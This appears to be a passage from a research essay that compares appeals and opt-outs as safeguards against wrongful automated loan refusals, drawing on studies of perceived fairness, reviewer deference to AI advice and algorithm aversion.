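Participants in the loan experiment never learned whether Kim should have got the loan, so their ratings can't show whether an appeal corrects mistakes. Suppose two lenders each receive 100 appeals from people they wrongly refused. One invites each person to explain their case to a polite employee and reverses 10 refusals. The other offers only a "review" button and reverses 60. People who read descriptions of the two procedures might well rate the first lender as fairer, though the second corrects six times as many mistakes.

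People also judge a process by its result. In a 2020 experiment, Ruotong Wang and colleagues found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this affected their ratings more than being told the algorithm was biased against some groups. Researchers often use a character like Kim to avoid this effect, but real applicants know their own result, and those who win an appeal will probably think better of the process than those who lose.

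*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) proposes that people judge fairness mainly against their own understanding of how a system works. How carefully they do so would depend on their motivation, their mental capacity and how relevant the judgement seems. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, Marta could wrongly believe that the lender checked the phone bill, therefore think the refusal fair, and see no reason to appeal.

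Perceived fairness matters for its own sake, and people may rarely use an appeal procedure they distrust. But a lender can raise its fairness ratings by writing kinder letters, without correcting any files. Anyone comparing safeguards therefore needs a separate measure of whether decisions are correct.

### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

Both safeguards can lead to a person reviewing the case, so both depend on how well that person reviews it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that US policymakers are quickly making human involvement the default safeguard for AI in government. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the overseeing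 these policies require. In his view, the policies then do harm by giving agencies false confidence in faulty tools. He also criticizes the right to obtain human intervention after an automated decision. He proposes that agencies produce evidence that a planned form of oversight works, and win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen gave participants criminal pretrial case files with or without a risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the score made participants' predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's own, so on balance they overrode it in the wrong cases.

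Real judges also often override risk scores. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied US bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A person's chance of a good review may therefore depend heavily on who does it. *Man and machine* also cites research on sentencing in which a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

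Reviewers can also follow bad advice too readily. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without advice. The researchers also chose how often the suggestions were wrong, and a radiologist who used a real tool for months might learn when to distrust it.

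Language models raise the same problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model deferred to it even when it was wrong. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, explanations for an AI's advice sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. People also defer more when the advice is hard to check.

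Deference on this scale would weaken both safeguards. If the lender's reviewers saw the software's refusals and overturned only 20% of the wrong ones, appeals in the simple model's starting case would reverse 1.1 wrongful refusals per 1,000 eligible people instead of 2.7. If the underwriters also saw the score, the opt-out would prevent at most 0.5 instead of 1.2.

### Hiding the score, or showing the evidence

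The benefit of an opt-out that keeps the AI score from the underwriter depends on how strongly such output sways people. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to pick three of five candidates for a job, using résumés that signalled race. In each trial, two white and two non-white candidates were similarly qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes per job and saw either no AI advice or simulated advice that was neutral or biased.

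For high-status jobs, participants without advice picked more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time. When the simulated AI recommended only white candidates, this rose to 90%, and when it recommended only non-white candidates, it fell to 9%. Even people who called the advice poor often followed it. Previous experience of hiring made no detectable difference.

The participants were online volunteers rather than recruiters, and they had no good reason to reject the advice because the candidates had similar qualifications. Even so, the result counts against opt-outs in which the software still scores everyone and a manager looks at the score.

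Hiding the output does harm when the software is good at the task. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles, where people sued by companies respond in only 6% of cases. If nobody responds, the company can ask for a default judgment, and court staff spend about four minutes checking whether its papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% should have been refused because of defects and 10% should have been for a smaller amount. Unaided officials were evidently missing errors, and almost nobody appeared in these cases to point them out.

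The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. In half of the case reviews, the student had a language-model assistant that recommended an answer on each legal requirement and quoted the supporting passages.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
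| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Proof that the person agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |

The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement. Students who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and 26% faster than those who didn't. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted a few that unaided students had avoided. The evidence on the worst cases is thin, because only 11 reviews in each group involved defects that should have blocked the judgment. Students with the assistant caught nine of these, compared with eight for students without it. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1,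 a 2025 model, so a current model would probably have a larger lead over an unaided person.

These results are more consistent with the hiring experiment than they seem. The law students could open the cited page and see whether a date was there, while the people who picked candidates had nothing to check the recommendation against. This suggests that a reviewer should see a list of the debts in Marta's file and where each came from, which would lead her straight to the phone bill. Showing her a score of 0.81 would encourage her to agree with it without giving her anything to check.

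Reviewers' decisions also depend on when they see the AI's advice. In a 2022 experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists either record a provisional reading before seeing an AI's advice or see the advice from the start. Those who recorded their own view first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. A lender that adopts this order would get more independent reviews, but its reviewers would also reject some good advice.

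An independent reviewer can still be inaccurate, as research on face recognition shows. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people caught about 80% of the software's false matches at its strictest setting. The researchers describe these reviewers' ability to tell true matches from false ones as moderate, with a sensitivity score (d′) of about 1. Under the standard formula, someone with that score who catches 80% of false matches also rejects about 44% of true ones. Much of the 80% therefore comes from a general tendency to reject matches. The researchers also found that a stricter setting leaves fewer errors, but those that remain are harder for people to spot.

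Apart from the judges, hardly any of these reviewers heard from the person affected. No one told the radiologists that a suggestion was wrong, whereas Marta can send her reviewer a letter from the phone company. Experiments on unprompted oversight therefore probably understate how well an appeal works for someone with evidence. They are a better guide to routine sign-off and to appeals in which the person can only press a button.

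*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that organisations train reviewers on cases where the software is known to be wrong and make sure that overriding it doesn't harm reviewers' careers. Time also matters. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on overseers with tight schedules and many cases. The law students had ten minutes per case, more than twice as long as court staff spend.

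### When people choose a human, and what they gain

Before they see any result, people often prefer a human decision-maker. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people rated identical assessments lower when they thought an algorithm had produced them. Yurrita and colleagues (2025) report that most earlier comparisons of purely human and purely automated decisions had similar results.

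But the preference can reverse. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, in *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, gave 200 participants the same detailed explanation for a decision by a person or by software, and participants rated the software as fairer. Those who knew more about AI favoured the software more strongly. Organisations rarely explain human decisions in such detail, so people may trust human judgement partly because they don't see the reasons behind it.

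Experiments with real choices are more useful than ratings, which commit people to nothing. In 2019 Chiara Longoni and colleagues offered about 200 business students a free assessment of their stress levels, and told every student that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. Of those offered a doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered a computer. Students who avoided the computer gained nothing in accuracy, since the stated rate was the same for both.

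In other cases, people do worse by choosing a human. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), participants could earn a bonus for accurate forecasts, for example of how well students would do on a business degree, and chose whether to tie it to a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the human forecasters. They seem to have forgiven human errors more easily. If applicants react like this, news reports about one bad automated refusal could lead many of them to opt out of software that makes fewer errors than the underwriters.

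Some people have good reasons to prefer software. In an experiment with real choices, Florian Pethig and Julia Kroenung found that unemployed women were more likely to choose an algorithm to assess their job prospects if the alternative was a man than if it was a woman. The experiment didn't test which evaluator was more accurate. An opt-out that doesn't say who will decide would leave out information that matters to these women's choice.

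*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) comes closer to a test of exit, with three experiments on people whom an AI judged repeatedly. They could stop dealing with the AI or invest in improving their qualifications for the next round. Participants rated the AI as less fair when it was biased against their group, but the bias didn't change how willing they were to continue. Leaving didn't get them a human decision, so it wasn't an opt-out. Still, the result is a reason not to use fairness ratings to predict how many people would leave.

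These experiments show that a preference for a human is a poor guide to whether the human will decide better. Dietvorst and his co-authors could show this because forecasts have a right answer to check against. Loan applicants don't get that kind of feedback. Marta would see only her own result, so she couldn't tell whether an underwriter who refused her had made a mistake.

### What people want from an appeal

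In April and May 2019, the Australian government asked for comments on proposed ethical principles for AI, one of which was contestability. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, read the 116 published submissions and analysed the 65 that discussed appeals or remedies. The contributors mostly wanted the kinds of appeal that already exist for human decisions, with an internal review by the organisation followed by an ombudsman, tribunal or court. They wanted an easy and affordable procedure, an explanation to base a challenge on, and a remedy such as a new decision or compensation. Many also wanted a legally enforceable right to appeal.

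Several contributors explicitly asked for human review in their submissions, and two academics wanted it even when a person had made the original decision with the help of software. Others worried that reviewers could be tired, complacent or biased. National Australia Bank pointed out that people might not decide the same case the same way twice, and Adobe said that internal reviews could burden small businesses. The consultancy KPMG's forum on AI objected to putting "the onus of contest" on victims alone, and some contributors wanted group actions.

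Lyons and colleagues warn that the sample doesn't represent the public, because most submissions came from universities and companies. Few came from people who had recently experienced a wrong decision, such as welfare recipients disputing a debt. Contributors were also designing a system rather than using one, which may explain why nearly all of them relied on familiar institutions.

In a 2022 study, Henrietta Lyons and co-authors asked members of the public to choose between appeal procedures that differed in who did the review, whether the person appealing could take part and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick answer. A human reviewer who listens will often be slower, so a lender usually can't offer all three without hiring more staff.

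Open answers in the loan experiment show the same conflict. Of the 267 participants, 75 wanted more human involvement, while 47 said leaving people out made the process quick and 39 said software removed human prejudice. In a preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest after a loan refusal. Twenty-eight named the factors and their weights, and ten would contest the use of AI at all. American credit disputes don't cover the weights, and the ten who objected to AI would need an opt-out. Those ten were 17% of the group, far more than the share who refused Delta's face scans, but stating an objection takes less effort than opting out.

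Experiments do not always confirm the concerns that people raise in interviews. Before their 2025 experiment, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rented out homes to holidaymakers. Twenty judged a decision-maker's integrity partly by the type of model it used, and participants asked to be told clearly which rule they had broken rather than given a probability drawn from other people's behaviour. In the experiment, clear rules did not lead to higher integrity ratings than probabilities. Perhaps the interviewees had a stake in the matter and thought harder about it than online participants who read a short description.

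People who have actually appealed complain about more basic problems. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of them had received no instructions on how to appeal or no reply. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer the survey, but a participant reading about Kim would never encounter these failures.

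### What paid participants in invented cases can't show

Participants in the loan experiment took a median of 7 minutes and 41 seconds and earned the same whatever happened to Kim. They couldn't lose a home, miss a deadline or worry that the bank would hold an appeal against them. The researchers also told everyone whether an appeal existed, whereas a real applicant may never find out. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many people would appeal. Records of insurance appeals show that most of the protection is lost because people don't appeal.

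People paid to review decisions in a study also face different pressures from real reviewers. A law student in a study has no quota to meet and no manager who will ask why she reversed a colleague. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the research on human oversight consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, scored with proxy measures. Such studies can show whether people are able to find an error, but a lender's staff may be able to find one and still not try.

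No published experiment appears to have given some people an opt-out and others an appeal, and then counted how many got the right decision. The loan experiment comes closest, because one of Kim's two appeals, a fresh decision by a different person, resembles the result of opting out. Participants rated it about the same as reconsideration by the same system. But Kim had already been refused, so participants weren't rating a choice made before the decision, with a longer wait and no knowledge of what the software would have decided. The two appeals also differed in whether Kim could add new information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a human decision.

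A lender or a public agency could run the missing experiment by randomly offering applicants an opt-out, an appeal, both or neither. With its starting figures, the simple model predicts 117.3 wrongful refusals per 1,000 eligible people with appeals and 118.8 with opt-outs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, the experiment would need about 730,000 eligible applicants in each group. About 21,000 would be enough if the lender or agency also recorded what the software would have decided about people who opted out, so that it could count the refusals each safeguard prevented or caused. This smaller figure assumes that underwriters and software make their mistakes independently.

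Researchers could run a much smaller version in a laboratory. They could pay participants for a task with a right answer, have software wrongly reject a third of the good work, and offer an opt-out or an appeal with real money at stake. They could then see who uses each safeguard and who gets paid correctly. The error rate would be unrealistically high and the appeal unrealistically easy to find, so the results would help compare the two safeguards but not predict how many of a lender's applicants would use them.
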